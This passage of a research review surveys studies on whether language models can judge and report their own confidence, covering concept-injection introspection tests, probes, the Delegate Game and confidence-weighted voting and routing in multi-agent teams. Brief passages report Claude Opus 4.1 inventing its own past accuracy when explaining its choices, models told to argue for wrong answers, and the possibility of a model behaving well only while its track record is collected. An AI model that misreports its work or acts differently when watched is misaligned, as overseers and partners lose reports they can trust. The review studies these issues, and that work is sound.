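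The models largely agreed on which questions were hard, especially in general knowledge, and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. To see how much of their calibration was shared, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply paired with its result. This left each model's calibration unchanged, but its replies no longer lined up with the other models'. Pairwise calibration rose on every benchmark except one maths set. So in the real data, most of the information in one model's confidence was also in the other's, and it cancelled out when the two were compared.

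Even the shared view was less accurate than it seemed. Moran and Whiting compared how hard the models thought each general-knowledge question was with how hard it actually was for them. The correlation was 0.59 over all questions, but fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

Other models' opinions often predicted a model's results better than its own opinion did. Moran and Whiting picked a representative model for each benchmark, asked it about each question 20 times, and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average of single replies from all the models. The average predicted the chosen model's results better in six of seven cases and nearly tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the average had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own confidence.

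The exception to the pattern was a set of competition maths problems, where pairwise calibration averaged 0.072 and persisted even between models of similar accuracy. This effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their answer on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, because they are testing whether a model can assess its capabilities without using them.

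A group would have little reason to object to confidence that comes from attempting the problem. The group's accuracy depends on whether the confidence is informative, and an attempt is a good source of information. Bahrami's observers also looked at the screen before saying how sure they were. The objection matters when a group wants to save effort by deciding in advance who should take a question, because a model that has to solve a problem to find out whether it can saves no effort. If every member is going to answer anyway, the attempt adds no work.

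The benefit vanished among pairs of reasoning models, where differences in confidence had no significant relationship to differences in performance. This is a more serious problem for a group because most leading models now reason step by step, so asking each one whether it can do the task is unlikely to help much.

These results depend partly on how Moran and Whiting questioned the models. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure would both say yes, so the comparison would treat them as equally confident. The models also replied before giving their official answers, whereas people in group experiments usually rate their confidence afterwards. More detailed ratings of finished answers might work better.

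The yes-or-no replies seem to have left out useful information. Moran and Whiting built a deliberately simple classifier that used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its own ability, including words such as "maybe" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted the model's results better than the model's 20 repeated replies did. With GPT-4o on academic questions, the classifier's AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the replies. The useful information was in text the model had written, but the classifier, an outsider, used it better than the model did.

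### Private information is not introspection

Ashuach's result is evidence that a model's states contain information about its correctness that other models' states lack. The researchers extracted this information with a probe they had trained on a record of right and wrong answers, so the result is not evidence that the model itself reads it.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on agents that keep beliefs they judge unjustified, distinguishes three ways a system can have information. The system may contain the information, so that someone examining its states could recover it. It may use the information to choose an answer or decide whether to revise a belief. And the information may be available to the system when it judges itself. A system can contain information without using it, and can use information that is unavailable when it judges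 itself. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated one model's right and wrong answers with an AUC of 0.85, while the model's own judgement scored 0.74.

An experiment on a different kind of internal information shows that what a model's hidden state contains can differ greatly from what the model reports. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a strong disturbance to its internal activity while it processed one of them. They then asked the model to identify that sentence, and trained a probe to identify it from the model's hidden state.

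Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the released version, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's states therefore contained the information long before the model could report it. The probe even scored 37% on the untrained network, whose connections were still random, so a probe can read information from the states of a network that nobody would credit with self-knowledge.

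The disturbances were artificial and several times stronger than the model's normal activity, and locating one is a different task from judging whether an answer is right. The released model did much worse, scoring 38%, when Rubin and colleagues introduced the disturbance a few layers later. But the experiment shows that a successful probe is weak evidence of what the model itself can report.

A correct report also doesn't show that a model has information outsiders lack. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model has to use its hidden states to call a film review positive, yet nobody thinks it is introspecting when it does so. Similarly, a model could say "I'm probably right" because the question looks easy, which an outsider could also see. The paper re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw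 only the input did as well, so the models need not have introspected to make their predictions.

Self-reports are indispensable only if a model has information that outsiders lack, its reports draw on that information, and a probe cannot extract it. The studies of correctness give some support to the first condition for factual questions, but none to the third, because Ashuach and colleagues used a probe to find the information.

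Private information is therefore a reason to read a model's states. A partner who sees only the model's text cannot read them, but might benefit from a self-report that contained the same information. However, the replies that Moran and Whiting collected contained almost nothing that would help a partner choose between two equally accurate models. So a model's states can contain useful private information that never reaches the group.

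## Can a model read its own confidence and act on it?

A model can use its confidence without stating it, by answering the questions it is likely to get right and skipping the others. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out tests that psychologists use on animals into the Delegate Game, a team task for language models.

### The Delegate Game

The model and a teammate share one score, the number of questions the team gets right. For each question, the model either answers it or hands it to the teammate. Beforehand, the model sees which of 50 similar questions the teammate got right. Ackerman made up these results, so the teammate could have any level of accuracy. Each model had already taken a baseline test alone, so Ackerman also knew which questions it had got right.

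To score well, a model should keep a question only if it is more likely than its teammate to answer correctly. Suppose the model is right on 80% of one half of the questions and 20% of the other half, while the teammate is right on 50% of both. Either would score 50% alone. If the model keeps the first half and hands over the second, the team scores ½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of GPT-5 that answers without step-by-step reasoning. Half the tests used hard science questions and half asked about obscure facts, and each kind came in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

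A model might simply hand over the questions that look hard, such as long ones full of symbols. Ackerman therefore recorded visible features of each question, including its topic, its length and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it. Where answer probabilities were available, the model also estimated what share of college-educated people would get the question right. Ackerman then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together after removing what other variables predict. With one control, z, the formula is

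r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Let x be whether the model got the question right in the baseline test, y be whether it chose to answer in the game, and z be how easy the question looks. If x and y correlate at 0.4, and each correlates with z at 0.5, the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2.

Many models had a significant partial correlation on at least one of the four sets of questions, but few did on all four. The highest correlation was 0.3. Newer models generally did better.

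Past correctness is a harsh standard, because a model can follow its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. Ackerman's other measure was entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A model's entropy over four options is 0.24 bits if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, and 1.85 bits if it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In the best model, the partial correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to answer or delegate had a magnitude of nearly 0.5. Models did worse on this measure when they reasoned step by step, but their final answers then had so little entropy that it could not predict much.

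In the standard game, the delegate option competes directly with the possible answers, so a strong preference for one answer could make the model less likely to delegate even if nothing in the model assesses that preference. Ackerman therefore tested some of the more successful models in a version where they first chose only whether to answer. The correlations were weaker but generally remained.

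This is good evidence that the models' decisions draw on something related to their own uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that they draw on private information, because Ackerman did not control for other models' confidence. Still, the game revealed more about the models' uncertainty than asking them directly how confident they were. Their stated ratings followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than their game decisions did, and usually followed entropy less closely.

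### Having a signal and using it well

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than the better partner would have had alone. The team gained 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than the better partner would have done alone.

One reason is that many models delegated too little or too much. Nearly all of them delegated more to a better teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. GPT-5 was the most reluctant, and OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in all but one of their tests. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The pattern was similar when there was no teammate and models could skip questions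 instead, so they were probably not misjudging the teammate.

Models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations of its decisions would have misled a partner who relied on them. The model reported the teammate's record fairly accurately but invented its own, giving its past accuracy as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

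Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the confidence signal separately from the rule for acting on it. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of their multiple-choice questions correctly. When they let it decline questions, it declined 56.6% of them. Its earlier answer probabilities predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

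To test whether confidence causes these decisions, the researchers altered it inside Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions on which it was confident and, separately, over 25 on which it was not. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model considered new questions. At one extreme it declined 66.5% of the questions, and at the other 7.0%. Its accuracy on those it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The intervention clearly affects whether the model answers, but it may alter an inclination to decline as well as confidence, because the researchers selected the 50 questions partly by how much probability the model gave to declining.

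In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to ask a better-informed model for help whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%. But according to the curve the researchers fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to answer or ask for help at a threshold of about 46%. GPT-4o therefore handed over too many questions in this test, whereas it usually kept too many in Ackerman's game. A partner who learned how cautious it was in one setting could not easily allow for its caution in another. A short program, however, could apply the threshold exactly to the same calibrated probabilities.

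The confidence that models state in words can also predict whether they will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' answer probabilities. The AUC of stated confidence for predicting whether a model would stand by its answer was typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher than its AUC for correctness.

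Kumaran tested whether the models were using a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness to decide whether to commit, by removing the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remaining part still predicted commitment but was almost unrelated to correctness. The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini Flash 3. If one of these models reports 90% confidence to a partner, that figure is better evidence of whether the model will stick to its answer than of whether the answer is right.

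### Injected concepts

A model's confidence can affect its decisions without the model judging how confident it is. Tests of introspection therefore often create an internal state that can't be inferred from the text, then check whether the model can report it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic compared Claude models' activations when a prompt asked about a particular word with their activations when it asked about other words. The difference gave a pattern representing the word's concept. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. This excluded cases where the model inferred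 the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept talking about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations just before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its judgement of whether it meant the word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

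### The case against

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. One set of labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the text, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the more common label. The models had probably been classifying the text rather than reading their hidden states.

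In the other experiment, Lindsey's, an injected concept puts a model in an unusual state, so the model could pass the test by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

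This shows that the models could not tell where the oddness came from, but it doesn't explain away their ability to detect an injection. In Lindsey's trials, the text was the same with or without an injection, so any difference in the reports must have come from inside the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* makes this reply and argues that detecting an internally caused anomaly can meet the paper's definition of introspection.

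Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, support a position between the two. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama detected 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 75% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was. Some of the detection may also be suggestibility, since in 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands.

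### Between the signal and the report

Several studies from 2026 examine why a model may fail to report a signal present inside it. *A mechanistic study* injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to name the position or say "none". The models located 44% to 66% of the injections on average, though the researchers had picked concepts that were easy to locate. The researchers traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Router" heads helped select the position, while "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported one. Resetting the gate heads to their normal activity suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

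*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that a different kind of gate in Gemma 3 27B, a set of internal features, makes "no" the default answer. The researchers also removed the pattern of activity that the model uses to refuse requests, because they suspected that training it to refuse had also taught it to deny having internal states. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lindsey's 20% may therefore also understate what a model could report after different training.

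Some models fail to report changes to their internal activity that probes can detect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether their computation had changed. They did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5007. Yet probes on two of the models detected the change with accuracies of 96% and 75%, where guessing would score 50%. After training for the task, one model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration (AUC 0.647), which a partner who recorded only its answers would have missed.

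*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an artificially induced "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it without error, but without that training it reported the state barely more often than in matched controls.

In their November 2026 experiment, Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo 3 32B to find a disturbed sentence. When they moved the disturbance a few layers later, the model's score fell to 38%, while the probe's fell only to 83%. They also argue that even success on this task proves little. In untrained networks, a probe could still read the trace of a strong disturbance 256 tokens later, so the location may be unusually easy to find. A model could therefore report the location without being able to judge how reliable its answers are.

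Whether a model can report information may depend on where the information is stored. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters, each of whom gave hidden weights to features such as price and noise. Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state weights. Over the same period, the information moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports may be better able to use it.

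### Has the dispute narrowed?

Researchers now agree more about the facts than about what to call them. Some models can report some changes to their internal activity that can't be inferred from the text, usually without identifying much about what changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Whether detecting an anomaly counts as "introspection" is partly a question of definition, which more experiments of this kind won't settle.

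A group needs to know whether the ability extends to a model's doubts about its own answers, and injection experiments can't show that. The closest evidence is discouraging. When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B just before it answered, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from the model's answer probabilities. They found no sign that the model used any further information about correctness when it declined to answer. None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026, and newer models did better in Ackerman's game, so current ones may be more capable.

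### What a group can use

A model's confidence can help a group even if it comes entirely from public cues. If a model usually gets questions about obscure footballers wrong, and so hands them to a teammate who knows more about football, the team does better. But another model that read the same questions and knew both members' records could have made the same choice.

When a model has a private signal it doesn't use, the group can have a probe read the signal or train the model to report it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained to report an internal signal could be accurate under normal conditions, yet their reports often didn't change when researchers altered the signal directly. The models had learned to rely on something that usually accompanied the signal. Including such alterations in the training fixed most of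 the problem. Without that step, a model trained to report its uncertainty might do well on most questions but still report high confidence when a question looks easy and the model can't answer it. A partner reading the same question would probably also expect the model to be right, so it would have no reason to check.

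## Do teams of AI systems decide better with self-reports or outside estimates?

Weighting votes by self-reported confidence usually makes a team of language models little more accurate than a plain majority vote. Weighting by track records works somewhat better, and so does weighting by self-reports corrected using past results. But few of the relevant studies isolate the effect of the source of confidence. A clean comparison would keep the questions, the members' answers and the decision rule the same, and change only the source of the confidence numbers. It would also measure the team's accuracy, because better calibration may not change any decisions. If every member claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, all the votes still have equal weight after the claims are corrected to 60%.

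### Weighting votes

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison. Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano discussed 1,500 claims and judged whether each was true. The researchers ran every claim three times and applied different decision rules to the same discussions.

| Decision rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 73.2% |
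| Majority vote | 73.4% |
| Best single member | 74.4% |
| Votes weighted by track record | 75.1% |

The track record was an estimate of each model's reliability from about 25 labelled claims, converted to a log-odds weight. Weighting votes this way beat the majority vote by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4). With three voters and one fixed weight each, a weighted vote on a yes-or-no question amounts either to a majority vote or to following one member, so much of the gain may have come from learning whom to follow on which kind of claim. Stated confidence can vary from claim to claim, which should have let the team do better than a fixed-weight vote, but it didn't.

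Track records also helped when members were dishonest. When Stan and Napoletano told two of the three models to argue for wrong answers, majority voting fell to 36.9%, while weighting by track record still scored 73.4%. A model that is right only 20% of the time has a log-odds weight of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so its vote for "true" counts as evidence for "false". Self-reports don't protect against dishonest models, which can claim any confidence they like. But a model that behaved well while researchers collected its record, and badly afterwards, would keep its high weight until someone updated the record.

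Stated confidence often has little effect on a team's decisions because models give nearly the same number every time. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave a confidence of 85 or more for almost all its answers, so weighting votes by confidence was practically the same as counting them equally.

There are exceptions when the voters are repeated attempts by one model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) took 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks, and weighting them by stated confidence beat an unweighted vote. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence weighting changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 percentage points, depending on which of three methods was used to train the model. The model that lost accuracy gave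 confidence ratings clustered on a few values.

### Correcting self-reports before the vote

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) tested whether post-hoc calibration makes self-reports more useful to a team. Eighteen models wrote programs and stated their confidence in them. The method multiplies a model's stated confidence by the ratio of its recent accuracy to its average stated confidence, with separate corrections for low, medium and high confidence. If a model has been right 60% of the time when claiming 90%, its next claim of 90% becomes roughly 60%.

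The team then chose the program with the highest total confidence behind it. For pairs of models in which only one was right, the last two columns of the table give the share in which that model was more confident, counting ties as half.

| Programming test | Team accuracy, raw confidence | Team accuracy, corrected | Right model surer, raw | Right model surer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.5% | 95.3% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
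| MBPP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 49.9% | 81.3% |
| BigCodeBench (hard) | 13.9% | 27.9% | 42.4% | 63.4% |

The gain on HumanEval could be due to chance, but the gains on the other two tests are clear. On BigCodeBench, following the more confident of two models was worse than tossing a coin, because the weaker models tended to state higher confidence. Raw confidence also left the leading programs tied on 60% to 79% of the tasks, and Armstrong broke the ties by a fixed order of model names. With random tie-breaking instead, correction gains 9 to 13 percentage points on all three tests.

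These results show that corrected self-reports are better than raw ones, but not that the self-reports themselves are useful. The correction includes each model's success rate, and a vote weighted by success rates alone might have done as well. The team-accuracy experiments didn't test this, because they compared only raw and corrected confidence. Armstrong did try success rates alone as a calibration method, and on BigCodeBench they were better calibrated than MARGIN when both started without any history.

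MARGIN also requires feedback on whether every model's answer was right, including the answers the team rejected. When Armstrong supplied this feedback only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, the average calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 percentage points. A team that checks only the answers it uses could therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Delegating votes

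Voters can also pass votes to one another. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided Qwen3-1.7B's 128 answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group gave part of its vote to its own most common answer and passed the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. Those groups did the same with what they received, until every vote was assigned to an answer.

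Each group keeps a share of its vote equal to one minus its entropy, where entropy is scaled to run from 0 to 1. A group whose eight answers all match keeps its whole vote, while a divided group gives most of its vote away. This is an outside estimate because it is based on agreement among samples, without asking the model how sure it is.

Sakai and colleagues worked out when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose k groups favour one answer and m favour another, with n groups in total. Let α be the share of its vote that a side keeps, r = (1 − α)/α, and λ the share of its delegated votes that goes to the other side. With subscript 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority, the minority wins if

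n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The wrong answer kept 28.7% of its vote, and 53.4% of the rest went to the right answer. The right answer kept 32.7% of its vote, and 48.1% of the rest went to the wrong one. After these transfers, the right answer won. The ten groups had reached the same answer by unrelated reasoning, while the six had reasoned alike.

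The formula doesn't measure which side is right, so if the model is more consistent when it is wrong, delegation makes the mistake harder to overturn. Over 12,032 academic questions, delegation scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote on the same answers. A rule that chose the right answer whenever at least one group had it would have scored 44.7%.

The researchers also asked the model whether its own answers were true. This self-check predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.70 for agreement within groups. They concluded that the vote should not include the self-check. The AUCs do not show how much accuracy the team would have lost by including it, and larger models may judge their own answers better.

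### Choosing who gets the task

Voting requires every member to answer, which is expensive. A team can save effort by deciding beforehand who should take each task. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, built such a system from three copies of GPT-4, with instructions to specialise in reasoning, retrieval or coding. Each agent's confidence in a task is

c = λ × stated confidence + (1 − λ) × past success rate

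Each agent's score, c, is the sum of its stated confidence, weighted by λ = 0.6, and its success rate on tasks of the same type, weighted by 0.4. Tasks go to the agents in turn, and an agent whose c is below 0.5 offers its task to the others. If no agent reaches 0.5, all three answer and vote. In one example, the coding agent received a task that combined probability and programming. Its stated confidence was 0.45 and its success rate on maths was 0.27, which gave a c of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.38. The reasoning agent had a c of 0.72 and took over the task.

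The full system was right on 82.4% of 700 tasks, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote of the three agents and 65.3% for a single GPT-4. Without stated confidence it scored 78.1%, which suggests that adding self-reports to the track record helped. Wang and Shu did not test stated confidence alone, but accuracy was 78.7% with λ at 0.9, which nearly removes the track record. Taken at face value, these results mean that self-reports and the track record are about equally good and work best together.

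There are reasons to doubt these figures. Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Wang and Shu report 1,382 calls to GPT-4, but 700 self-assessments and 700 answers would take 1,400 calls, even before any delegation. They also report that the system scored 77.3% when agents had to keep every task but 61.8% when agents were simply given tasks in turn, although the two set-ups should be nearly the same.

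Even if the figures are right, the self-reports may not involve introspection. Each agent is asked whether the task matches its expertise, but the agents are copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, so anyone who read those instructions could make much the same judgement.

### Self-confidence against a trained router

A router is a program that decides which model or method should handle a question. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of routing competition maths problems, all given to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In the "self-confidence gate", the model first estimated its chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the estimate was at least 70%, it made one attempt, and otherwise it worked through several rounds of self-correction. Another method used a router trained on past results from more than 3,000 problems,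 which chose a method based on the problem's wording and information such as its difficulty rating.

| Policy | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always one attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Trained router | 61.2% | 41,600 |
| Self-confidence gate | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 |

The gate solved far more problems than the trained router while using a similar number of tokens, but the router had a harder choice. It could also give up or choose two methods that used many more tokens, and it had learned to predict which method would work with the fewest tokens, which was a single attempt for 57% of its training problems. A router trained to make the gate's simpler choice might have done much better. The gate barely improved on always self-correcting, since it used about 5% fewer tokens but solved slightly fewer problems.

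Yang and colleagues also asked two other models to predict whether gpt-oss-120b would succeed in one attempt. Its own predictions had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.768 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.743 for Llama 3.1 70B. This favours self-reports, but gpt-oss-120b gave usable estimates for only 329 of the 423 test problems, and the other models had not seen its past results. The researchers did not run the gate on the other models' predictions, so we don't know how much the difference in AUC would affect the number of problems solved. The advantage may not extend to other subjects. When gpt-oss-120b judged its finished answers, its AUC was 0.885 in maths but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two versions of a biology test.

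Other routing results are mixed. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites a finding by Ramirez and colleagues that simple confidence measures compare well with trained routers at sending hard questions to stronger models. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) compared choosing a model based on the question's content with passing the question on after seeing the first model's output. Under the same budget, both methods produced small and uncertain gains.

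### Passing work on when unsure

When a small model hands a question to a larger one, the team gains only if the small model would have been wrong and the large one is right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this on 250 school maths problems with two Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters. They had the small model answer each problem ten times and sent the larger model the problems where those answers disagreed most.

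The small model alone scored 37.2% and the large one 48.4%. The team scored 52.8% when it passed 56% of the problems to the large model, compared with 43.5% when it passed on the same number at random. The team could beat the large model because the small model was right and the large one wrong on 8.8% of all the problems. But the ten extra answers made the team about 39% more expensive than always using the large model. With five answers instead of ten, the team scored 52.0% and cost slightly less than the large model.

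Pishehvar and colleagues also show how easily such results can mislead. On invented arithmetic problems, disagreement predicted the small model's mistakes with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A formula that counted the digits and operations in each problem did about as well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83. A perfect router would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 percentage points on those problems, so a better confidence signal could hardly have helped.

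In a smaller experiment, disagreement alone predicted when passing a question on would help with an AUC of 0.73. Adding a probe on the small model's hidden states raised the AUC to 0.85, but the team's accuracy stayed at 57.7%. Further tuning raised the AUC to 0.90 and the accuracy to 61.5%, a gain of only one right answer on the 26-question test.

### Self-checking and checking by others

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, so a different model should make a better checker. Team results that would confirm this are hard to find. In the maths study by Yang and colleagues, self-correction solved 78.5% of the problems, a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer solved 84.9%, and a larger group discussion solved 88.9%. But every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, so the study didn't test checking by a different model. The two teams also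 used about 8 and 13 times as many tokens as self-correction, so the improvement may come from the extra work rather than from separate checkers.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* predicts that an independent judge would reduce the overlap between team members' errors, while a judge that is the same model as the members would not. The paper does not test this prediction.

A stronger outside model can also help or hurt for reasons unrelated to its confidence estimates. Stan and Napoletano used GPT-4.1 mini, which is stronger than any of their three team members, to combine the members' answers into one, and this scored 71.8%, less than a majority vote. When GPT-4.1 mini judged arguments about each claim without using the team, it scored 78.8%, more than any way of weighting the team's votes. An experiment that used GPT-4.1 mini as a verifier would have to separate its ability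 to judge the members from its ability to answer the questions.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies compares self-reports with a probe and a verifier on the same team's answers. To do so, researchers could take five open models from different developers, with similar accuracy, and record their answers to several thousand two-option questions. They would collect every confidence signal after the answers were fixed, so that no signal could change an answer. The log-odds rule would then combine the same votes under each of these conditions:

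| Condition | Source of each member's probability |
|---|---|
| Track record | The member's overall success rate |
| Raw self-report | The confidence it states |
| Recalibrated self-report | Its stated confidence, corrected using past results |
| Probe | A classifier on its hidden states |
| Verifier | A different model that reads the question and answer |
| Outside estimates combined | Track record, probe and verifier together |
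| Everything combined | The same three plus the self-report |

Every condition that learns from past results should use the same labelled questions. Otherwise, self-reports would be at a disadvantage, as they were in the polar bear study. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) follows part of this design. It uses the same voting rule throughout and weights search agents' repeated attempts by stated confidence, token probabilities or how well the retrieved documents support the answer.

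The most informative comparison is between the last two conditions. If adding the self-report makes the team more accurate, the self-report contains useful information that the outside estimates missed. If the recalibrated self-report only matches the track record, the team benefits from knowing which members are better, but not from what they say about particular questions.

The researchers should score the questions on which the members disagree, because positive weights cannot change a unanimous answer. Suppose two conditions produce different answers on 10% of these questions, with one condition right on 6% and the other on 4%. An experiment would need about 2,000 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the members disagree on a quarter of all questions, the experiment would need about 8,000 questions in total.

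A few controls would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers should report how often at least one member is right, which caps the accuracy of any weighting, and how accurately the verifier answers the questions itself. They should also include a simple estimate of each question's difficulty to see whether the other signals add information beyond it. Because the log-odds rule assumes independent errors, they should compare it with a rule that learns from all the members' signals together. They should then repeat the test on a new subject without refitting anything, since probes and corrections often get worse on new subjects and self-reports might degrade less.

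The same recordings could also be used to test decisions about when to pass a question to a stronger model, if that model answered every question too. Each condition would have to pass on the same number of questions, because a condition that passed on more would benefit more from the stronger model's ability, even if the condition's confidence estimates were no better.

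## Does modelling itself make an AI more cooperative?

A group that votes on an answer needs to know how reliable its members are. Partners who act at the same time must instead predict what the other is about to do. For example, two people painting a wall will get in each other's way if both reach for the same corner.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that machines would work better with others, and treat them better, if they had a model of their own attention. Experiments give some support to the claim about working together, since small networks trained to predict their own attention coordinate somewhat better. But they seem to do so mainly because they become easier for others to predict, which may not require a self-model. The experiments did not test whether such networks are more willing to cooperate.

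### Graziano's case

To control movement, the brain keeps a body schema, a rough and constantly updated model of where the limbs are and how they bend. The model leaves out details it doesn't need for this, such as tendons and bone structure. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, Graziano (2017) proposes that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, the process that boosts some signals at the expense of others. This attention schema contains nothing about neurons. According to the theory, when people use it to describe attending to an apple, they report a mental grasp of the apple that has no physical properties, and they call it awareness.

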